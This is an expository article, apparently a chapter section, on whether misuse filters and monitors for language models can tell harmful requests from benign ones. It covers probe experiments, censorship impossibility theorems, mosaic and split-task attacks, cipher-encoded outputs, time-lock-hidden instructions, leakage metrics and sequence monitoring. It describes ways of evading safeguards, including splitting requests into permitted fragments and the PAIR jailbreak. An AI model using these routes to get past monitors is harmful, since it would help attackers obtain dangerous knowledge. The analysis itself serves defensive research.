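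The "harmful intent" in the study's title was visible in what the user asked for, because the harmful prompts came from collections of openly harmful requests. The probes detected that intent, but they did not find a single place in the model where it is stored. Two ways of condensing the activations gave directions about 73 degrees apart, and each separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well.

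### Probes on matched pairs

Harmful and harmless prompts in such tests usually differ in topic as well as purpose. A probe can do well by learning which topics are dangerous, but it will then block people who work on those topics for good reasons. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested for this with 70 matched pairs, each containing a harmful request and a similarly phrased legitimate one on the same topic. The paper gives the example of one person adapting a malicious program for unauthorised use and another analysing it while responding to an attack.

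Schwarz trained probes on five models, using 100 openly harmful and 100 ordinary prompts for each, and set the thresholds to catch about 95% of openly harmful prompts. The probes and thresholds then stayed the same for the matched pairs:

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests flagged (of 70) | Legitimate requests flagged (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 |
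| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 |

The same probes flagged at most three of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. A company that tested only on XSTest would have concluded that its probe rarely blocked legitimate users.

The probes still captured some of the distinction, scoring the harmful request higher than its legitimate partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores also varied with the topic, so a legitimate request on one topic could score higher than a harmful request on another, and no single threshold worked well across topics. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%.

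Other types of probe trained on the same broad data flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Schwarz also built probes from better training data, about 3,000 labelled requests in 43 categories, and these did much better. With thresholds set on separate requests from the same collection, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On three further sets of pairs, they caught 56% to 91% and flagged 5% to 14%. The failure in the table is therefore due to the particular probes and thresholds used there, not to activations in general.

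Probes trained directly on matched pairs and tested on held-out pairs did even better. On the three models Schwarz tested this way, AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995 and the average error rate was 4% to 11%.

A classifier that used only words and two-word phrases reached an AUROC of 0.955 with the same kind of training, and adding activations to a text-only classifier did not measurably improve it. Most of the difference within the pairs was therefore visible in the wording. Activations had a clearer advantage when the classifiers were trained only on the broad data. The word-based classifier then fell to 0.535 on the matched pairs, barely better than guessing, while the activation probes in the table stayed above 0.7.

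The pairs are an imperfect test. Language models wrote them, and Schwarz alone reviewed and labelled them. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels on individual requests across all four sets of pairs but found the phrasing similar in only 72% of pairs. And 70 legitimate requests are too few to measure false-alarm rates around 1%.

### Identical requests with different purposes

Even in a well-matched pair, the harmful request asks for help with a different action than the harmless one. Schwarz's labels describe that action, not the sender's private purpose, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups is well above 0. By the TV inequality, an average error rate of 4% requires a TV of at least about 0.92, apart from sampling error. The early probes did badly on these pairs even though the text contained plenty of evidence, which is why more suitable training could help.

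The museum questions are a harder case because the thief and the visitor want the same action from the model. If the model also receives exactly the same input from both, TV is 0 for the activations as well as the text, and every probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

More training data would not help a probe distinguish thieves from visitors who type the same question. Suppose the museum could tell the service which of a million people who typed it later turned out to be thieves, and the service trained a probe on the model's activations for those requests. The activations would be the same for both groups, or would vary randomly in the same way. The probe could learn at most what share of the people who ask this question are thieves, and it would have to give that same estimate for everyone who asks.

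## What do the impossibility-of-censorship theorems prove?

When a thief and a museum visitor send the same request, no computation on that request alone can tell them apart. Another group of theorems concerns the text rather than the sender, and shows that, under certain assumptions, no filter can always tell harmful text from harmless text. These theorems are often broader than the claim about the thief and the visitor, but most of them do not support it.

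### Censorship as a function

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, use "censorship" for any method by which a provider controls what goes into a language model or comes out of it. The provider chooses a set P of permitted strings, where a string is any piece of text. The censorship function f leaves a permitted string alone and replaces any other with a permitted one, such as "I am unable to answer":

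f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise f(x) = x′, where x′ is in P.

The rules that define P can be syntactic or semantic. A *syntactic* rule, such as a ban on the words in a list, restricts the form of a text, while a *semantic* rule, such as a ban on instructions for breaking the law, restricts its meaning. A computer can check a word list quickly and without error, but a text that passes the check may still mean something forbidden. Many providers therefore use semantic rules and have another language model apply them.

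Glukhov and colleagues argue that no semantic filter can guarantee safety, however good the model behind it. They want providers to treat misuse as a computer security problem, where engineers expect some attacks to succeed and so try to limit the damage.

Their definition does not depend on who sends the request. If "when does the museum close on Thursdays?" is in P, it is in P whether a thief or a visitor asks it.

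### Programs and Rice's theorem

Language models can write programs, and a provider may want to block any program that does harm when run. Glukhov and colleagues connect this task to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. Rice proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Mathematicians call such a question *undecidable*.

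No checker can always determine whether a program will ever print the word OPEN. Suppose one could. For any program A, we could write a second program that runs A with its output switched off and then prints OPEN. The second program prints OPEN only if A stops, so the checker could determine whether A ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every program. The same reasoning works for other properties of a program's behaviour, including harmful ones.

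Real computers have limited memory, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. In principle, a checker could run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state of its memory, which would mean it repeats forever. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so this method is impractical. Glukhov and colleagues point out that antivirus companies still struggle to predict what programs will do.

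The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that is right about nearly every program, only one that is right about all of them. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that for one common type of Turing machine, a fast algorithm can determine whether a program stops in a share of cases that approaches 100% as programs get larger.

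The result holds because the machine's memory is a tape with a left end, and almost all randomly chosen programs soon run off that end, which stops the computation without a proper halt. The argument fails for a tape that is endless in both directions, where the paper's method settles only the programs that contain no instruction to halt, about 13.5% of the total. Programs that people write are also very different from random ones, so the result doesn't make malicious software easy to detect. But it does show that an undecidable problem can still be easy in almost every case.

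A provider could also block every program that its checker cannot verify. This would stop all harmful programs but also block some harmless ones, and Rice's theorem does not establish whether that would be half of them or one in a billion. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, accepts that attackers may not be able to find the unverifiable cases reliably, and adds that insisting on verification may be "overly conservative".

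### Invertible transformations

The second argument works for texts of limited length, so it avoids the objection about unlimited memory. It uses *invertible transformations*, which are rules that turn each text into another so that anyone who knows the rule can recover the original. Ciphers are the most familiar example.

Glukhov and colleagues make two assumptions. The first, which they call invariance, is that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded if the recipient can decode it. This is reasonable, since an encrypted burglary plan is still a burglary plan to someone with the key. The second is that the model can apply any transformation a user describes. Models in 2023 often made mistakes at this, but the researchers expected models that could run code to manage it.

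They then prove that if the filter has no information about which transformations the recipient can undo, the only consistent choices for P are to permit every text up to the length limit or to permit none.

The proof needs only one permitted text, a, and one forbidden text, b. Let g be the transformation that swaps a and b and leaves all other texts unchanged. Applying g twice restores the original, so g is invertible. When the filter receives a, the model may have produced it by applying g to b, and the recipient may know how to undo g. By invariance, a must then be forbidden, which contradicts the assumption that it is permitted. So P cannot contain one text and exclude another. Glukhov and colleagues give the same argument with matching sets of texts in place of a and b.

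For example, let a be "The museum closes at five" and let b be a full plan for the theft. A recipient who knows g can recover the plan from the sentence about closing time.

The contradiction arises because invariance makes permission depend on what the recipient knows, while the filter has access only to the text. The thief's questions create a similar difficulty, since the filter has no access to their purpose either. The difference is that the theorem does not account for how often each case occurs. It requires only that a recipient *may* know g, so the filter would have to forbid the closing time for everybody even if only one recipient in a trillion used this code.

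This is a worst-case standard that no provider needs to adopt. A provider that accepts some errors can permit a and forbid b, but it cannot tell from the theorem how many errors will follow. To find out, it would need to know how often an innocent-looking text carries a hidden meaning, which is the kind of frequency a likelihood ratio measures.

The swap in the proof would also be useless to a real attacker. The user must already have the forbidden text b to describe g, so they learn nothing from receiving b in code. Glukhov and colleagues note that attackers usually don't know the model's answer in advance, so they need a general-purpose cipher. Ordinary ciphers tend to produce text that looks like nonsense. A filter that rejected nonsense would catch many of these outputs, but it would also block people with honest reasons for encoding something.

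The theorem covers only filters that check the output alone. A monitor that also reads the prompt may find the description of the code there. Glukhov and colleagues call methods that combine several sources "global". They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover global methods, but they expect their other two arguments to apply to them.

The theorems also leave out methods that read a model's internal activations. The stated reason is that activations could at best be a proxy for what a text means, and so could not support a guarantee. That may be true, but a monitor can be useful without a guarantee. The relevant limit on activation probes is the data processing inequality, which applies even when no guarantee is required.

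### The mosaic argument

The third argument is the closest to the museum example. Glukhov and colleagues use the name *mosaic prompts* for requests whose answers are all permitted but combine into something forbidden. They write the forbidden whole as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where e₁ to eₙ are the permitted parts and S is the structure that joins them. In the museum example, the parts are the closing time, the type of glass and the location of the delivery entrance. S is the thief's knowledge of how to turn these facts into a plan.

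A filter can check that each part belongs to P, but if the user asks for the parts in separate conversations, the filter never receives them together and never receives S. Syntactic filters have this problem as much as semantic ones, since a list of banned words doesn't help if none of the parts contains a banned word.

Taken literally, the argument implies that no useful service can block any text, since any text can be broken down into letters and every useful service permits letters. But a user who asks for a forbidden text one letter at a time must already know the text to ask for the letters in the right order. Glukhov and colleagues make this point themselves and say that the practical risk has to be judged case by case. The user must know how the parts fit together and which requests will produce them. They add that the user might sometimes learn how the parts fit together from the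 model too.

The existence of a decomposition therefore shows very little by itself. Its importance depends on how much of the whole comes from the answers rather than from the user. A thief who has planned ten burglaries brings nearly all of S and needs only local facts, but a beginner with the same three facts may not know what to do with them. Measuring the service's contribution requires a theory of information leakage, which this paper does not provide.

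Glukhov and colleagues do describe a defence that would work in principle. The provider could restrict the model to a list of approved inputs and outputs, then check every combination of them in advance. The model would become little more than a large lookup table, and there would soon be too many combinations to check in practice. A list of only 1,000 approved answers contains about 166 million sets of three and about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

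The paper's claim that defence against mosaic prompts is "in most cases futile" is an informal judgement, not a theorem, and it doesn't account for the service's other users. The argument explains why a filter that judges content will pass each fragment, but a monitor can also consider how unusual a request is. The bound from total variation distance (TV) rules out that approach only when ordinary users send the same requests about as often as attackers do.

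### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that run faster than the model they protect. The proof uses problems from cryptography that a computer could solve in principle but not in a reasonable time.

Their theorem starts with a program G that generates innocent prompts. G can be almost any such program, as long as it has a very large number of different prompts to choose from. The filter must let most of G's prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. The theorem states that for every such G there are a second prompt generator G′, roughly as fast as G, and a language model M′ with two properties:

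- Prompts from G′ cause M′ to produce harmful output.
- No filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish the prompts of G′ from those of G.

The second property depends on the existence of *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Roughly, the proof hides a harmful instruction behind a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

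Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist. The original design, from 1996, depends on a long calculation in which each step seems to need the result of the one before. Cryptographers have found no general shortcut in decades of working with that calculation, although a large quantum computer would break the design. Newer designs use mathematical problems that may resist quantum computers.

The theorem applies only when the filter has far less computing power than the model. If the model can run for t steps, the formal version covers filters that run for fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were 1/2 and the model could run for a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to about a million steps, a millionth of the model's budget. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the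 final version of the paper, notes that real filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard. One of the largest, Llama Guard 4, has about 12 billion parameters. But a filter with a hundredth of the model's computing power would be far above the limit in this example, and the theorem does not establish whether it would fail.

M′ is also unusual because the researchers design it to look for hidden instructions and follow them. The theorem shows that such models exist, not that any company has released one. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter has no access to a model's internals, so it can offer a guarantee only if it works for every possible model. They also argue that weaknesses that seem artificial in theory often lead to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that experts considered purely theoretical until thieves used it to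 steal more than $60 million in 2016.

This reply is convincing for an auditor who must certify a model without seeing inside it, and Ball and colleagues recommend giving government auditors access to model weights. It is less convincing for a company that filters its own model, because the company can examine the model and test its behavior.

Two other versions of the theorem cover stronger filters, including ones that run longer than the model. These versions need only standard assumptions about encryption, but they require the model to cooperate with malicious users, either by sharing a secret key with them or by publishing a key they can use.

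Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's output. For every model M, they construct another model M′ whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the outputs of M, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the proof in more general terms and makes clear that it constructs a new measure of harm as well as a new model. The result therefore shows that filters fail for *some* definition of harm, but not that they fail for harms people had already defined, such as instructions for a burglary.

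The construction does close one gap in the earlier work, which is that a filter that refuses nonsense may catch an ordinary cipher. Here the text carrying the hidden content looks ordinary. The recipient also needs no secret shared with the model, only enough computing time. Ball and colleagues distinguish their method from mosaic prompts because it hides all the harmful content in a single text instead of dividing it among several. In that respect it is closer to a jailbreak than to a split task.

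### Three kinds of impossibility

A filter may be unable to separate two groups of texts because no algorithm is always right, because the algorithm would take too long, or because the groups don't differ. The TV bound concerns the third case, as does Sun and colleagues' finding that no useful defence is possible when requests arrive in fresh groups that look the same as ordinary traffic.

| Kind of limit | What it assumes | Does more computing power help? | Does it bound average error? |
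|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidable (Rice's theorem) | Programs with unlimited memory, and a checker that must be right about all of them | Not enough to make a checker perfect | No |
| Computationally infeasible (Ball and colleagues) | Time-lock puzzles exist, the filter is much faster than the model, and the model follows hidden instructions | Yes | Yes, but only for fast filters and specially constructed prompts |
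| Statistically indistinguishable (TV bound) | Malicious and benign users send the same requests about equally often | No | Yes, for every monitor |

A provider may be unable to tell the second row from the third, because in both cases its filter would flag harmful and innocent prompts at nearly equal rates. But the harmful prompts in Ball and colleagues' theorem are very different from innocent ones. M′ detects the hidden instruction in almost every prompt from G′ and almost never detects one in a prompt from G. A monitor that ran the same computation could separate the two groups almost perfectly, so the TV between them must be close to 1.

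Ball and colleagues therefore conclude that a filter needs computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its internals. That is sensible advice for prompts like theirs, but it would not help with the museum question about closing hours. A small filter can already interpret that question correctly. The question contains no program to analyse or hidden instruction to uncover, and it is far too short to conceal a puzzle.

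The claim about benign fragments therefore depends directly on the third row. Unlike the TV bound, Rice's theorem and the transformation theorem don't quantify a monitor's errors, because neither depends on how often people send a given text.

The proof of the TV bound in the third row is as certain as the others, but the bound has a weakness they do not, because it rests on an assumption about people that only evidence about users can test. Rice's theorem follows from the definition of a program, and the theorem about fast filters follows from a conjecture that cryptographers can test by trying to break the puzzles.

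## How much can someone learn from answers that are each permitted?

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, first released in July 2024, Glukhov and colleagues propose a way to measure how much forbidden knowledge comes from a service's answers and how much the user already had, which the mosaic argument doesn't measure. They then ask what a service would have to do to limit what users can infer, and what everyone else would lose as a result.

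### Measuring leakage

A jailbreak either works or fails, but an inferential adversary, who pieces together a forbidden answer from permitted ones, can succeed to any degree.

Let p₀ be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct forbidden answer before using the service, and p the probability afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define the *impermissible information leakage* as

leakage = p × ln(p/p₀),

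where ln is the natural logarithm. If the adversary's belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage is only about 0.02. Belief grows ninefold in both cases, so the logarithm alone would give both the same score, 2.20. Multiplying by p keeps the score low for an adversary who still thinks the correct answer very unlikely.

The formula compares a person's belief before and after using the service, so it measures only what the service adds. An expert who was already 90% sure of the answer can gain at most 0.11. The score does not reflect how dangerous the knowledge is.

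Suppose the thief's plan needs the right closing time, type of glass and entrance, which have five, four and three possibilities respectively. A beginner considers all 60 combinations equally likely, so p₀ is 1/60. Learning the closing time raises the thief's belief in the correct combination to 1/12, for a total leakage of 0.13. Learning the type of glass as well raises the belief to 1/3 and the total leakage to 1.00. Learning the entrance too makes the thief certain and raises the total leakage to 4.09. The last answer adds most of the leakage, whichever fact it supplies, so the amount leaked by answering the question about the delivery entrance depends on what the thief already knows.

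### The difference from mutual information

Information theorists usually measure learning by *mutual information*, the average amount by which observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This measure counts learning about every possible answer, whereas Glukhov and colleagues count only learning about the forbidden ones.

Suppose an adversary thinks four answers are equally likely and only one of them is forbidden. If the adversary becomes certain of one of the other three, that outcome contributes ln 4, about 1.39, to the average that defines mutual information. The impermissible leakage is 0, because the adversary has ruled out the forbidden answer. Glukhov and colleagues prefer to measure impermissible leakage because a service has no reason to stop people from reaching harmless conclusions. This preference causes a problem later, when they try to add up the leakage from several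 answers.

### Experiments

In the experiment that compared filter flags for split questions and jailbreaks, Glukhov and colleagues also measured leakage. The multiple-choice questions came from WMDP, a test set that stands in for hazardous knowledge. They selected 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. A small model played the adversary, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, with filters on its inputs and outputs, played the service. Multiple-choice questions let the researchers read off the small model's confidence in the correct option before and after it used the service. The table gives the results for splitting and for the jailbreak, an automated method called PAIR:

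| Adversary | Approach | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Splitting | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | Jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Splitting | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

For scale, an adversary who starts with no idea which of four options is right scores 1.39 by becoming certain of the answer and 0.95 by becoming about 81% sure. Splitting leaked more information than the jailbreak in every comparison, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be chance.

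For the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Glukhov and colleagues used 744 questions, added computer security as a subject, and tested four target models. Splitting again leaked more on average. One target had been through "unlearning", extra training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. This training cut its accuracy from 66% to 38% on WMDP and from 82% to 76% on a general knowledge test, but splitting remained about as effective against it.

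Splitting also failed in many cases. Some fragments lacked the context the target model needed. Other questions were about a single fact that nobody could work out from other facts, so the adversary's "fragment" just repeated the original question. Whether permitted answers can reveal a forbidden one depends on the subject, and a single fact may be easier to protect than a conclusion that follows from several facts.

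The WMDP questions were also a weak stand-in for forbidden knowledge. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing, so the researchers built a harder set of 50 biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models usually get wrong.

Brown and colleagues measured accuracy instead of leakage, so their results are not directly comparable, but they support the same conclusion. When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the correct answer 1.3% of the time. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. A weak model that split the questions and combined GPT-5's answers got 45.3% right, or 50.6% after it was trained to split them. Splitting improved accuracy little with o3-mini, which already answered 77.7% correctly when asked directly.

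GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the fragments, so many of them were not innocuous enough to get an answer. The experiment still shows that an attacker can learn a lot from the fragments a model does answer.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* extends the comparison from questions to tasks carried out by AI agents. Six of the seven agents it tested refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks given whole, but only 6% to 17% of those given in pieces. Failures on split tasks came mainly from mistakes in carrying them out, not from refusals.

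### The limit a safe service must meet

Glukhov and colleagues call a service safe against inferential adversaries if its leakage, averaged over any randomness in its answers, stays below a chosen limit. The limit must hold for the worst set of k questions an adversary could ask and for every set of starting beliefs the provider wants to guard against.

There are too many sets of questions to check one by one, so the provider can limit the leakage from any single answer to a small amount ε (epsilon) and then work out how the leakage adds up across answers. The rule for one answer cannot depend on what the same person asked before, because an adversary can start a new conversation for each question.

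Their composition theorem gives the total:

leakage from k answers ≤ k × ε + a dependence term.

The dependence term measures how much the answers reveal about one another once the forbidden answer is known. Suppose the forbidden answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One permitted answer gives a second digit, also 0 or 1, chosen by coin toss, and another states whether the two digits are equal. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the forbidden digit, so k × ε is 0. Together they reveal it completely, so the leakage is ln 2, or about 0.69, all of which comes from the dependence term.

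If the forbidden answer determines all the permitted ones, the dependence term is 0 and, by the theorem, the leakage from k answers is at most k × ε. This is the case in the museum example, where the correct plan determines the closing time, the glass and the entrance.

However, the proof has a gap. Its last step adds up terms for all possible answers, but the leakage counts only the forbidden ones, so the theorem can fail. For example, suppose a painting spends the night in the vault, and this fact is forbidden. The thief assigns a probability of 1% to the vault and 49.5% each to rooms B and C. One permitted answer reveals that the painting is not in room B, and another reveals that it is not in room C.

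Either answer alone raises the thief's belief that the painting is in the vault from 1% to about 2%, a leakage of about 0.014. The painting's location fixes both answers, so the dependence term is 0 and the theorem's bound on the total leakage is about 0.027. But the two answers together make the thief certain, a leakage of ln 100, or about 4.6, which is far above the bound. Weighting each answer by how likely the thief thought it beforehand, as the proof does, lowers the bound to about 0.014 and the leakage to 0.046, so the bound still fails.

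The proof works if every possible answer counts as forbidden, because the average leakage then equals mutual information. A provider could use that stricter measure but would have to treat harmless conclusions as leaks.

Mutual information also gives a lower limit on how many questions an adversary needs. In 2025 Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, considered a secret with K equally likely values and replies that each leak at most I bits on average. To find the secret with an error rate of at most d, an attacker needs at least

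((1 − d) × log₂ K − 1) / I

queries. With 1,024 possible values, one bit per reply and an error rate of 1%, that means at least nine. Halving the leakage per reply doubles the number.

Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler limit, log(1/d)/I, but it does not hold in general, because one clear reply can settle a yes-or-no question with no error. They tested seven models with jailbreaks and with attempts to extract hidden or deleted text. When attackers adapted to the replies, the number of queries they needed was roughly inversely proportional to the leakage per reply. Kaneko and Baldwin did not test tasks split across requests.

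### Withholding answers at random

A service can keep average leakage within a limit ε by answering only some of the time. Glukhov and colleagues adapt a method that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions. The service returns its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something useless, such as a blank. If the most revealing answer would leak M, setting t to ε/M keeps the average leakage from any one query at or below ε. If M is below ε, the service can always answer.

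If a forbidden question has four equally likely options, full disclosure leaks ln 4, or about 1.386 nats. A provider that accepts a total leakage of 0.5 nats over ten queries can leak 0.05 nats per query. The fraction of answers it releases, t, is then 0.05/1.386, or about 3.6%, and it withholds the rest.

An adversary who asks the same question ten times still has about a 31% chance of getting the answer (1 − 0.964¹⁰). The average leakage is 0.31 × 1.386, or about 0.43, which is within the limit of 0.5. The gap in the composition theorem doesn't matter here, because a single released answer already discloses the whole secret. But the average combines a 31% chance of learning the whole secret with a 69% chance of learning nothing.

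Planning for more queries does not reduce this risk. If the same total limit were spread over 1,000 queries, the service would release only 0.036% of its answers, but an adversary who used all 1,000 would still have a 30% chance of success. If the service planned for ten queries but the adversary made 100, the chance of success would rise to about 97%. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (2024) explains that total leakage from repeated independent observations approaches all the information in the secret.

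A limit on the average can also hide large differences between systems. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) compares two systems that each hold a secret with three equally likely values. In the first, an outcome that occurs a sixth of the time reveals the secret completely. In the second, every outcome leaves one value with a probability of 2/3 and the other two with 1/6 each. Both systems get the same score on a standard average measure, although only the first ever reveals the secret completely.

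Saeidian and colleagues therefore measure the leakage from each outcome separately. A designer can then limit the leakage from every outcome, from all but a small share of outcomes, or only on average. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) similarly distinguishes what one run of a system leaks from the average or worst case over all runs.

For the four-option question, if the limit on every outcome were below 1.386, the service would have to withhold every answer, since any release is a full disclosure. If the provider accepted a 1% chance of disclosure over ten queries, it could release only about one answer in 1,000.

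### What ordinary users lose

Random withholding affects benign users in the same proportion as malicious ones. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a withheld answer is worth nothing to the user, the average value of a reply falls to t times its value without withholding. At a t of 3.6%, a caterer who asks about the delivery entrance gets, on average, 3.6% of the value of an answer. If the caterer asks ten times, the chance of getting an answer is 31%, the same as for the thief.

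Measured as a monitor, this service blocks 96.4% of malicious requests and 96.4% of matched benign ones. It doesn't try to distinguish the two groups, so it works even when their requests are identical. The provider can spare most users by withholding only answers that might contribute to a forbidden one, but this still affects the matched benign requests.

A more general theorem covers every method that meets the leakage limit, not just random withholding. It measures usefulness by how much a benign user learns about their own question, and shows that this is at most the sum of

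- ε, the limit on forbidden leakage;
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one; and
- the information that the reply gives an adversary about permissible answers to the forbidden question.

The bound must hold for every forbidden question and every adversary belief that the provider considers, so the combination that gives the smallest sum sets the limit.

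Suppose the caterer thinks three entrances are equally likely, so a full answer provides ln 3, or about 1.10, nats of information. The complete burglary plan specifies the entrance, leaving no uncertainty about it. If every version of the plan is forbidden, there are no permissible answers, and the caterer can learn at most ε. With ε at 0.05, that is less than 5% of a full answer, however the provider designs the service.

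By contrast, the bound hardly restricts the reply to a visitor who asks about the café menu. The burglary plan has nothing to do with the menu, so learning the plan would leave all of the visitor's uncertainty in place. How much a benign user may lose therefore depends on how much their question differs from the forbidden one.

The theorem allows a reply to be more useful if it makes an adversary more confident in a permissible answer. When the only correct option in a multiple-choice question is forbidden, all the permissible answers are false, so steering people towards them would mislead the caterer as well as the adversary.

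The proof assumes that the benign user and the adversary have the same beliefs, described by one probability distribution. It also assumes that the service applies the same rule to both, so it doesn't cover a service that gives full answers to vetted users. Sun and colleagues derive a separate trade-off that depends only on how benign requests for the same capabilities are grouped, not on anyone's beliefs.

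### What the adversary already believes

All these limits depend on which starting beliefs the provider guards against. A full disclosure leaks more when the adversary thought the correct answer was less likely. It leaks 1.39 at a starting belief of one in four and 13.8 at one in a million, and the leak grows without limit as the starting belief approaches zero. At one in a million, with ε at 0.05, the service could release only 0.36% of its answers. To keep the limit usable, a provider has to assume that adversaries start with some minimum belief in the correct answer.

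An answer can also leak more to an adversary who already knows a lot. In the example with 60 possible plans, revealing the delivery entrance leaks about 0.055 to a beginner, but 1.10, twenty times as much, to a thief who already has the closing time and the type of glass. With ε at 0.05, the service could release 91% of its answers about the entrance if only beginners asked, but 4.6% if it had to guard against the better-informed thief. The service usually cannot tell which of them is asking, because the thief may have learned the other two facts from another account, another service or a visit to the museum.

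Guarding against everyone who might be partway to the forbidden answer would also fix the composition theorem. Each new answer would then leak at most ε on average (again weighting answers by how likely the adversary thought them), whatever the adversary had learned before, so k answers would leak at most k × ε in total, with no dependence term. But the service would have to treat everyone who asks about the delivery entrance as someone who may need only that fact to finish a plan.

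Choosing the range of beliefs is hard in practice. Saeidian and colleagues, whose measure also depends on starting beliefs, note that designers can sometimes estimate them. For example, population maps show where a person is likely to be before a phone reveals anything about their location. Providers of language models have no comparable map of what potential attackers know. Glukhov and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment by measuring the small model's beliefs directly.

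### The precedent in database privacy

People who publish data about individuals met a similar problem before language models existed. Glukhov and colleagues recount that early attempts to protect privacy removed names and other direct identifiers. This failed because combinations of the remaining details were often unique and outsiders could compare them with other sources. If a museum publishes an anonymous staff survey that lists age and job title, anyone who knows that its only conservator is 61 can pick out that person's answers. Each release of data, like each permitted answer, may look harmless on its own.

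Researchers responded with *differential privacy*, which limits what any release can reveal about one person. The publisher adds random noise to the results so that including or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor, e^ε. Wasserman and Zhou analysed this cap on ratios. For k releases with independent noise, the factors multiply to e^(k×ε), so the privacy losses add up as in the composition theorem.

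Unlike the average leakage limit, this limit applies to every possible output, so when ε is small it rules out even a small chance of full disclosure. It also doesn't require an estimate of what the adversary already believes, although researchers have long debated how well it protects people whose records are correlated.

Even so, repeated releases can use up the protection. Saeidian and colleagues cite a study reporting that Apple's data collection used a small ε for each piece of data but allowed a total of up to 16 per day. At an ε of 16, the factor is nearly nine million.

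Differential privacy also makes data less useful. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) cites Kifer and Machanavajjhala's 2011 "no free lunch" theorem, under which some loss is unavoidable. The loss can be small in a large database. Leaving out one visitor barely changes the average age of 10,000 museum visitors, so a little noise can hide each person and still leave the average accurate. But the location of the delivery entrance is a single fact that the thief and the caterer both need, so any noise that hid it from the thief would also hide it from the caterer.

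## Does reading a whole sequence of requests help?

A limit on what can be detected from a single request does not automatically apply to a series of them. If a service can tell that several requests come from the same account, it can judge them together. Two groups of users whose requests look identical one at a time may combine them in clearly different ways. How much this helps depends on how large that difference is and how many requests the task needs.

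### Requests that differ only in combination

Suppose a museum has an old building and a new one. Every user asks for the closing time of one building and the delivery entrance of either the same building or the other. Benign users choose the building for each question by a separate coin toss. Thieves always ask about a different building in each question, and are equally likely to ask for the old building's closing time or the new one's.

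| Closing time | Delivery entrance | Benign users | Malicious users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.25 | 0 |
| Old | New | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| New | Old | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| New | New | 0.25 | 0 |

In each request, half of each group asks when the old building closes and half asks where it takes deliveries. The total variation distance (TV) between the groups is 0 for either request alone, so a monitor that sees single requests can only guess. For the two requests together, the probability of each of the four possible pairs differs by 0.25 between the groups, so TV is 0.5. A monitor that flags every pair containing both questions catches all the thieves but also flags half of the benign users.

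Few services could accept that many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best monitor would detect only 2% of thieves, because any pair is at most twice as probable from a thief as from a benign user. Detection improves quickly with longer sequences. If every account sends seven such pairs, a thief's are always all mixed, but a benign user's are only once in 128 times. A monitor that flags accounts only when all seven pairs are mixed therefore detects every thief with a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%.

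The thief's original three questions can also stand out as a set. Suppose 30% of the benign users who ask about the museum ask for the closing time, 3% for the delivery entrance and 1% for the type of glass. If they chose their questions independently, about one in 11,000 would ask all three. A service that refused the third question from anyone who had already asked the other two would then stop every thief who used a single account and hardly anyone else.

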